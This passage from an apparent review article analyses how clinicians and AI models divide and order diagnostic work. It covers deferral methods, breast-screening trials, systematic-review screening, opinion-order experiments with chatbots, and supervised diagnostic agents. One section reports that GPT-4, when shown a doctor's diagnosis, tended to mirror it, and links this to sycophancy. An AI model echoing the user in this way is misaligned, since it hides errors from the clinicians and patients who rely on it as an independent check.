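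Another approach is to train the model without taking the person into account, estimate its confidence and the person's separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this works in theory if the model is flexible enough to learn every pattern in the data. It can fail when the model is more limited. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained to fit both groups fits neither. Training it together with the routing rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

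A model trained this way may perform poorly on the cases it always passes to the expert, so it can't safely take over when the expert is away. Madras and colleagues describe a change to training that keeps the model's own predictions useful in every case.

The evidence for these methods is mostly technical. Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers in their experiments. Mozannar and Sontag used real people's labels for some everyday images, but simulated the experts who read chest X-rays. Trials with real patients have generally tested simpler designs, in which a fixed threshold on a risk score determines who reads each case.

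### MASAI: one reader or two

In MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, one radiologist read every examination, and a second read only the riskiest tenth, which the model had given a score of 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software version in which examinations with that score included 87–90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, the ones found between screening rounds. The score is therefore much better at identifying cancers that radiologists already find than those they miss.

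The software also scored each suspicious region from 1 to 98, and marked only those that scored above 42 in the higher-risk examinations. Lång and colleagues limited the marks to avoid distracting the readers and causing false alarms.

In an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%. This reduction follows almost directly from the threshold. If a tenth of examinations get two readers and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45% fewer. The trial had to test whether women would be worse off as a result.

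The final results cover 105,934 women, 19 of whom the researchers excluded from the analysis. The rates below come from Gommers and colleagues, and the cancer counts come from an ecancer news report, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
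| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% CI) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Because the new method required fewer readings, the researchers accepted a margin of 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.2 between the groups. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the trial narrowly showed non-inferiority.

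ecancer reported that AI-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* lists "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". This is a correct description of what happened in the trial, where there were 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. But it doesn't establish that the AI caused a reduction. The confidence interval is compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers and with 18% more, which would be about three extra for every 10,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about four times in ten (p = 0.41). To show a reduction, the whole interval would have had to be below 1. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, accordingly calls the 12% figure nonsignificant.

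The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but most of the improvement came from the additional cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore probably not have appeared as interval cancers within two years. Some might have been found at the next screening round, so the AI helped doctors detect them earlier. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would be overdiagnosis. The position paper favours earlier detection as the explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive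 and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds would help settle the question, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 versus 89), large (38 versus 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small.

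Newspaper readers may also see the 44% cut in readings, the 29% increase in cancers found and the 12% figure together, as if they came from one analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes MASAI's three analyses separately because they cover different populations and outcomes. The increase in cancers found, for example, was not quite statistically significant at the interim stage. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Its radiologists were mostly very experienced, and a single reading by a less experienced radiologist might not be as safe.

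### Designs that leave some scans unread

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, used two thresholds, much like the simpler design in *Predict Responsibly*. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, marked 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no prediction for the rest. Radiologists still read every examination, but spent a median of 16 seconds on those tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a prediction.

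In PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group after statistical adjustment, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7–30.8%). They recalled a similar share of women in both groups. PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, but radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the result depends on how well the adjustment corrected for that choice.

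PRAIM also suggests how many cancers a programme would miss if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. The AI group had 154,891 of these examinations. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women for further tests and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 women recalled, compared with one for every seven across the whole AI group. Reading the "normal" examinations therefore produced many false alarms for each cancer found, but without it those 20 women would have received a clear result.

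Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared these examinations by itself, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. But this calculation includes only cancers that the radiologists found. The "normal" tag may have made the radiologists less careful, and any cancers that both they and the software missed would appear only in later follow-up.

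A Spanish trial, described in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 31,301 women and applied two reading strategies in parallel. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI software cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second strategy removed about two-thirds of examinations from human reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that it also found over 15% more cancers and led to about 14% more recalls.

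The results differed by type of scan. For ordinary digital mammograms, Elías-Cabot and colleagues found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and a recall rate 1.3% higher. For tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, both rates stayed about the same. In the trial's paired design, every examination also went through ordinary double reading, which protected the women and let the researchers see which cancers the software would have cleared. A hospital that used only the AI strategy would neither catch those cancers at screening nor learn then that the software had missed them.

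CoDoC, developed at Google DeepMind, is closer to strict deferral. It uses an existing diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or pass the case to a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes a similar system for judging how much scar tissue a liver has. The model was better at early scarring, and the radiologists were better at cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. In tests, dividing the cases between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 73.7–92.0%.

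| Design | What the score determines | Cases that no person reads |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the examination | None |
| PRAIM | Whether the radiologist sees a "normal" tag, an alert or neither | None in the study, 56.7% in the calculated scenario |
| Spanish trial | Whether radiologists read the examination at all | About two-thirds under the AI strategy |
| CoDoC | Whether the model or a clinician decides | All cases in which it uses the model's answer |

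MASAI and PRAIM provide good evidence for giving low-risk cases less attention. They provide weaker evidence for having no radiologist read them, because in both studies a radiologist looked at every woman's images. If nobody reads a group of cases, the hospital also stops learning about the model's errors in that group unless it checks a sample.

### Screening papers for a systematic review

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study that bears on a question. They search databases, read the titles and abstracts of what may be thousands of papers, and then read the promising ones in full. A model can divide the abstracts much as PRAIM's software divides mammograms. The model scores each abstract for relevance, excludes those with very low scores, sends those with very high scores on to full reading, and leaves the uncertain ones to people.

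Reading an irrelevant abstract takes a person about a minute, but missing a study could change the review's conclusion. The researchers therefore set the lower threshold for high recall (also called sensitivity), meaning that the screening keeps a large share of the relevant papers. If they would read 500 abstracts to avoid missing one relevant paper, the model should exclude an abstract only if its chance of being relevant is below 1 in 500.

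In an invented example, a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant.

| Model's score | Papers | Relevant papers | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 6,000 | 4 | The model excludes them |
| Uncertain | 3,500 | 76 | People read the abstracts |
| Very high | 500 | 120 | They go to full reading |

The model's threshold misses 4 of the 200 relevant papers, a recall of 98%. If people miss 5% of the relevant papers in the uncertain group, they lose about 4 more, so the review keeps about 192 and the whole process has a recall of about 96%. People read 3,500 abstracts instead of 10,000.

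In practice, researchers don't know in advance which 200 papers are relevant. They might read a random sample of 1,000 abstracts, find 20 relevant ones and set the threshold just low enough to keep all 20. Recall in the sample is then 100%, but 20 papers are too few to guarantee similar recall across the whole collection. A threshold that loses 14% of relevant papers still has about a 5% chance of keeping all 20 (0.86 to the power of 20). To rule out a recall below 98% with 95% confidence, the researchers would need to find about 150 relevant papers and have the threshold keep them all, and many reviews don't include that many studies in total.

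Agreement between two screeners is weak evidence that few studies are missing. The AI agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis agreed on 90% of the sampled screening decisions. But if only 5% of papers are relevant, a screener that excludes every paper would agree with a perfect screener 95% of the time. Two models may also miss the same studies, such as those that describe a familiar method in unusual words. If the missed studies have different results from the rest, the review's conclusion will be biased.

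How much a missed paper matters depends on what the review claims. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used language models to help extract and organise information from over 500 publications about the heat that cities release. They say their emphasis is on a common framework, not a complete bibliography, so a missing paper would do limited damage. A review that pools every trial of a drug makes a stronger claim, and a study it misses may never come to light, unlike a missed cancer, which eventually causes symptoms. The review's readers therefore need to know how the researchers set the threshold, how many relevant papers they used to set it, and how many papers no person saw.

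### Where the division breaks down

A threshold that works in one population can fail in another. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites in London in 2023, without affecting any woman's care. The researchers had set its thresholds using images from 2016. After about two weeks, they found that it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They reset the thresholds, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

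The AI still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts about as well on the new images as on the old, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on both. But a given score no longer corresponded to the same level of risk. A new machine can cause this change. In the older images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also saw large changes from week to week, which make a real shift hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

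Here the scores were too high, so the mistake was easy to see and would have caused unnecessary work. Scores that are too low, or an overconfident model, are more dangerous. Suppose the model in the 1,000-case example estimates its chance of error on hard cases at 10%, but the true figure is 30%. The person's error rate is 15%, so the deferral rule keeps every hard case with the model and the total goes back to 53 errors. The staff would notice only that they had fewer cases to read. Detecting the problem requires testing the model on cases with known answers, to see whether it is wrong about 10% of the time when it estimates a 10% chance of error.

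Deferral also requires someone to be available to take the cases. If the number of hard cases in the example rises from 100 to 300 and the number of easy ones falls to 500, the person has three times as much to read. With enough staff, the system makes 66 errors. If the staff can still read only 100 of the hard cases, the model has to decide the other 200 and the total rises to 96.

Cases can also wait in a queue, but waiting has drawbacks. The basic formula sets a fixed penalty for deferring each case, whereas *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) varies the penalty with the state of the queue. As the queue grows, such a system should defer only the cases where the person would help most. This makes good use of limited staff, but a patient's chance of seeing a doctor then depends on how busy the clinic is that day.

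A long queue can also tire the reviewer. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing methods assume people perform equally well all day. Their system counts the cases a person has handled and uses a fatigue curve to predict how accuracy will fall. They report better results than other deferral methods when the same share of cases is passed on. The curves come from psychological research, so a clinic would need to check whether its own staff tire in the same way. In the 1,000-case example, passing on the hard cases stops helping once fatigue raises the person's error rate on them from 15% to 30%.

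Even when AI reduces total human work, it may leave more work for the staff who are in short supply. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI in British screening services, where a further review called arbitration settles disagreements. Ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3% because the AI and the first reader disagreed more often than two human readers did. The researchers counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, which put the saving in reading time at 32.1%. In some services, radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. A service with plenty of radiographers and few arbitrators could therefore save about a third of its reading time and still have a longer queue for arbitration.

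## Who gives an opinion first

In many workflows, the model and the person both judge the same case, instead of the case being deferred to one of them, and the designer has to decide who answers first. The order matters because people tend to shift their judgment toward an opinion they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A language model's answer can shift in a similar way when its input includes someone else's opinion.

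An early randomized trial of chatbots in diagnosis let doctors choose whether to consult the chatbot before or after forming their own opinion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders marked the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points).

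GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting. Goh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap between GPT-4's score and the doctors', but the trial didn't test that. The doctors could consult the chatbot at any stage and for any purpose, and some may have done so only after settling on a diagnosis. Later studies fixed who gave an opinion first to see what difference the order makes.

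### Three possible orders

| Order | Whose answer can shift toward the other's | Independent answers on record |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers first | The person's | The model's |
| The person answers first, and the model receives that answer | The model's | The person's |
| Both answer separately, then someone compares the answers | Neither, until the comparison | Both |

If the person gives an opinion first, either of the last two rows can apply, depending on the software. An image classifier receives only the image, so what the radiologist has written doesn't affect its output. A chatbot receives whatever the doctor types, which may include the doctor's diagnosis.

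People can also anchor on their own first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. One group saw an image classifier's predictions together with the X-ray. The other group recorded provisional answers before seeing the predictions, and could then revise them. The researchers favoured images on which experts had disagreed, because anchoring should be easier to detect there.

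The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised an answer when the AI disagreed with it, and in those cases they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. They also rated the AI as less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its answer immediately gained only marginally from agreeing with it more, because they followed its errors too. The radiologists anchored on the AI only minimally for findings that could threaten the animal's life, which suggests that they checked those more carefully.

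### A trial of both orders with a chatbot

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and scoring system that Goh and colleagues had used. The 70 participants were 39 doctors in training and 31 senior doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The researchers wrote instructions for GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner, but did not retrain it.

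In the AI-first group, doctors pasted the case into the chatbot and read its analysis, which listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, doctors solved the case with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, recorded their answers, and pasted both the case and the answers into the chatbot. The chatbot was supposed to analyse the case independently, then produce a synthesis, a table showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The doctors then kept or revised their answers. The synthesis was optional in the AI-first group, and both groups could discuss the case further with the chatbot.

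The paper describes a design in which the doctor and the AI assess the case independently, but their assessments were not fully independent in either group. Doctors in the AI-first group read the model's answer before writing their own, and in the AI-second group the model received the doctor's answer along with the case.

| Condition | Mean score | Whose answers these are |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | The AI-second group's first answers (43 doctors, 146 cases) |
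| AI second | 82% | The same doctors' final answers to the same cases |
| AI first | 85% | The AI-first group's final answers (27 doctors, 108 cases) |
| Model alone | 87% | 30 of the model's answers from the AI-first group |

The trial had no separate group that worked without AI, so the seven-point rise in the AI-second group compares the same doctors before and after they used it. This removes differences in skill, but the rise also includes whatever they gained from looking at the case again. Doctors who knew that help was coming might also have put less effort into their first answers. That seems unlikely to explain much of the rise, because their initial 75% is close to the 74% that Goh and colleagues recorded for doctors who had no chatbot.

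The AI-first group's ten-point advantage over conventional resources has a different weakness. It compares one group's final answers with another group's first answers, so it depends on the two groups being equally able. The researchers randomized sessions of up to five doctors rather than individuals, and the two groups differed quite a lot in size.

The paper also gives three scores for the model alone: an average of 87% in the results section, a median of 89.5% in the discussion, and 90% in the abstract, which appears to be the median rounded up. The doctors' scores are averages, so 87% is the right figure to compare with them. Neither group of doctors outscored the model, so neither order showed complementarity. With only 30 model answers, though, the trial could easily have missed a small difference in either direction.

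The AI-first group's total score was 3.0 points higher, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

In that second result, 8.9 percentage points is about a third of a mark, because the final diagnosis and next steps account for 4 of the 19 marks available per case. Everett and colleagues also compared these scores using a simple test on individual cases. Unlike their analysis of the total score, this test does not account for the same doctor having answered several cases, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. They call the whole trial exploratory.

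They also argue that tailoring the chatbot for collaboration explains why doctors in their trial improved when those in the 2024 trial did not. This is plausible because the model alone scored about the same in both trials. But no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot, and the participants had more experience with AI. About 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

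### When the second opinion follows the first

During the sessions, the trial's facilitator noticed that the model's supposedly independent analyses seemed to follow the doctors' answers. Everett and colleagues then examined 29 AI-second encounters from two of the six cases. In 14 of them (48%), the model's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. To estimate chance agreement, they compared the doctors' initial answers with 29 analyses of the same two cases from the AI-first group, where the model had not received a doctor's answer. Only one (3%) included all three diagnoses. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of the AI-second analyses and 24% of the AI-first analyses.

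This analysis was unplanned, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched. The model making the diagnoses listed five and the doctor listed three, so it could include all of the doctor's and still add two. The overlap doesn't show that the model's leading diagnosis changed or that its answers got worse. Still, a difference this large on the same two cases is hard to explain by chance.

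The model had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. This was a weak safeguard, because a language model generates its answer from all the text it has received, including any text it is told to disregard. The researchers also point to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can develop when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The role in the prompt may also matter. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) tested different roles for language models on clinical cases and found that the choice of role can influence the model's output.

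A second opinion is useful because agreement makes the first opinion more likely to be right, and disagreement makes it less likely. Both are weaker evidence if the first opinion influences the second. In this invented example, a doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 750 right. The table compares a model that never sees the doctor's diagnosis with one that does.

| | Model doesn't see the diagnosis | Model sees the diagnosis |
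|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right diagnosis, of 750 | 600 | 720 |
| Agrees with a wrong diagnosis, of 250 | 25 | 150 |
| Agreed diagnoses that are right | 96% | 83% |
| Wrong diagnoses it disputes, of 250 | 225 | 100 |

When the independent model agrees with the doctor, the chance that the doctor is right rises from 75% to 96%. When the anchored model agrees, it rises only to 83%, but the doctor sees the same reassuring message. The anchored model also catches far fewer of the doctor's errors. Its one advantage is that it flags 30 correct diagnoses instead of 150, which may make it more pleasant to use.

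Withholding the doctor's answer from the model prevents this. The software sends the model only the case and stores its analysis, while the doctor records an answer without seeing that analysis. Once both answers are fixed, the software shows them together or has a model compare them. In the trial, doctors could have pasted in the case first and their answers later. A few AI-second participants did paste in only the case, contrary to the instructions.

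*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a study with this kind of separation. The researchers tested several models on 40 cases and chose one. Later, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same cases alone, then saw the chosen model's suggestions and reassessed the cases the same day. The physicians couldn't look anything up between the two rounds, so outside reading could not explain why they changed their minds.

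The comparison also needs checking, because a model that writes it has both answers in its input and may again favour the doctor's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model failed to display its synthesis of the two answers in 10% of the cases where the AI answered second. If the software keeps the original answers, the doctor can check any summary against them.

Doctors who use an ordinary chatbot have to make sure themselves that the two opinions are formed separately. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany typically described forming their own view first and then using a language model to check it. This keeps the model from influencing their first judgment, but the check is independent only if they don't tell the model which diagnosis they suspect.

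### Suggestions during the consultation

Some systems give suggestions continuously, before either side has settled on an opinion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested one with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with patients that a language model simulated from prepared case descriptions. The assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. The affiliations listed in the paper include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

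Each consultation was randomly assigned to show or hide the assistant's suggestions. The doctor could see them in 140 consultations but not in the other 120, and could not use other diagnostic aids in either condition. At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other family doctors, who did not know whether the suggestions had been visible, judged whether the diagnoses were correct.

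After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was on the doctor's list in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Doctors working with the assistant did not differ significantly in performance from the assistant alone.

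The researchers looked for overreliance in the consultations where the assistant's main suggestion was wrong. The assistant ran in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations with a wrong suggestion | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched it | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
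| Other consultations | 89 | 73 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 73 (82%) | 47 (64%) |

The assistant was probably not to blame for all 29 matching errors, because doctors made the same mistake as the assistant in 40% of these consultations when its suggestion was hidden. Some cases probably mislead both. The assistant also heard only the answers to questions the doctor asked, so a doctor who pursued the wrong idea could lead it to the same mistake.

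The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study can't establish overreliance or rule out a large amount of it. The raw counts are consistent with doctors following visible suggestions more often, by a similar margin whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Accuracy could still rise because more suggestions were right than wrong. Experiments that plant wrong suggestions can test their effect more directly than this study, where they arose naturally.

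The benefit came mostly from the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. This pattern may be misleading because the researchers defined difficulty by how badly doctors had done without the assistant. A case that happened to go badly in a few unaided consultations would count as hard and then seem to show a large benefit from the assistant.

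This design leaves no record of what the doctor would have thought alone. The assistant's suggestions can influence which questions the doctor asks, and the answers then influence the next suggestions. Asking the doctor for a provisional diagnosis at the end wouldn't produce an independent opinion, because the assistant has already helped determine what the doctor knows.

### Choosing an order

The best order depends partly on who is more accurate. If people who answer first are less inclined to follow the model, as Fogliato and colleagues found, they will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers. Suppose people correct 20% of the model's errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct answers when it goes first, but correct 50% and wrongly change 15% when they go first. With a model that is 90% accurate, the final answer is right in 87.5% of cases if the model goes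 first and 81.5% if the person does. With a model that is 70% accurate, the figures are 72.5% and 74.5%. The two orders are equally accurate when the model is 75% accurate.

These rates are invented, but a clinic could measure its own for each type of case. In the example with the 90% accurate model, both orders do worse than the model alone, so changing the order would not be enough for complementarity.

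Recording an answer before seeing the AI's seems to add little time. Fogliato and colleagues found that it did not lengthen the task. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took about 11 minutes, and the AI-second group averaged 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute and a half could still be too much in a crowded clinic, and rushed doctors may enter a token first answer to reveal the model's.

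Patients may also care about the order. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* surveyed 524 people about which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Nearly 63% chose a doctor working alone, 27% chose a doctor who then consults AI, and 8% chose AI followed by a doctor's review. The survey measured trust and did not test which arrangement is more accurate.

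The strongest reason to ask the person first is that it leaves a record, so a hospital can see what the doctor changed after consulting the model. Everett and colleagues found that, in the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They could not make the same count for the AI-first group, because those doctors had not first recorded their own opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that a doctor should form hypotheses before consulting the system and then verify any disagreement, but it presents this as a framework, not a tested method.

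## Models that draft or raise alerts and clinicians who sign off

The design of much clinical software determines whether the model or the clinician goes first. When a model drafts a note or a treatment plan, the clinician starts from its answer. When a model raises alerts, it responds to what the clinician has just entered. The clinician signs off in both cases, but the errors they may overlook in a draft are the model's, while those in a record with alerts are mostly their own.

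### A plan that waits for a physician

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". It takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation specific to that patient.

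g-AMIE asks about symptoms and medical background until it can list some possible diagnoses, then asks questions that help to tell them apart. Before ending the chat, it summarises what the patient has reported and invites corrections. Another AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. After the chat, a further agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

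A physician later opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript beside the note and the message. They can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until the physician approves it, so the physician is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview.

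The researchers tested the arrangement in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. The actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rules as g-AMIE and, like it, wrote a note and a message. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

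| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct, according to an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis during the visit, and those in the study had not been trained to withhold it or to consult by text. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The results support the claim that g-AMIE can prepare a case for review, but not that it would outperform these clinicians in their ordinary work.

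Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time a physician needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians thought that 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant edit. They changed the plan most often, for example by adding tests or a more urgent level of care. They also shortened g-AMIE's notes, often by removing its reasons for the diagnosis. But the independent raters found no significant improvement in diagnoses or plans after the edits. Editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13.

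That conclusion depends on the raters being right. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have had different purposes in mind, since a medical note is also used for billing and by other clinicians. The reviewers also could not question the patient directly, which several wanted to do.

### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with it in the five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat. A physician watched the whole conversation over a video call and could interrupt, but did not have to approve AMIE's messages before patients saw them.

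The supervisors were to stop a chat if they saw an immediate danger to anyone, serious distress or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. They stopped none of the 100 chats, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. They commented on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's statement that a patient's past operation was still to come.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. No test confirmed the eventual diagnosis for 52 of the patients, and the treating clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visit, so it could have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. AMIE also produced management plans, which the researchers withheld from patients and clinicians. Physicians who didn't know whether a plan came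 from AMIE or the clinicians rated AMIE's plans about as safe, but less practical and less cost-effective.

The handoff to the clinic was unreliable. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary, which research staff had to send by email. They found the preparation helpful in 75% of the other 44 visits. The study can't show that AMIE saves time overall, because it had no comparison group and a physician had to supervise each chat from beginning to end.

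### Warnings during the visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see patients on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that reviews the electronic record while the officer fills it in.

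Whenever the officer leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

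Penda changed the timing of these checks more than once. In an earlier version, officers had to request feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back.

Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which AI Consult seems to have worked as intended. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the tool.

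For the study, Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI Consult. The first month was an induction period with training but no further encouragement, and Penda then promoted the tool during the main period.

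| | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors (95% CI) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Reduction in treatment errors (95% CI) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the main-period results imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The tool therefore prevented a treatment error in roughly one visit in 14.

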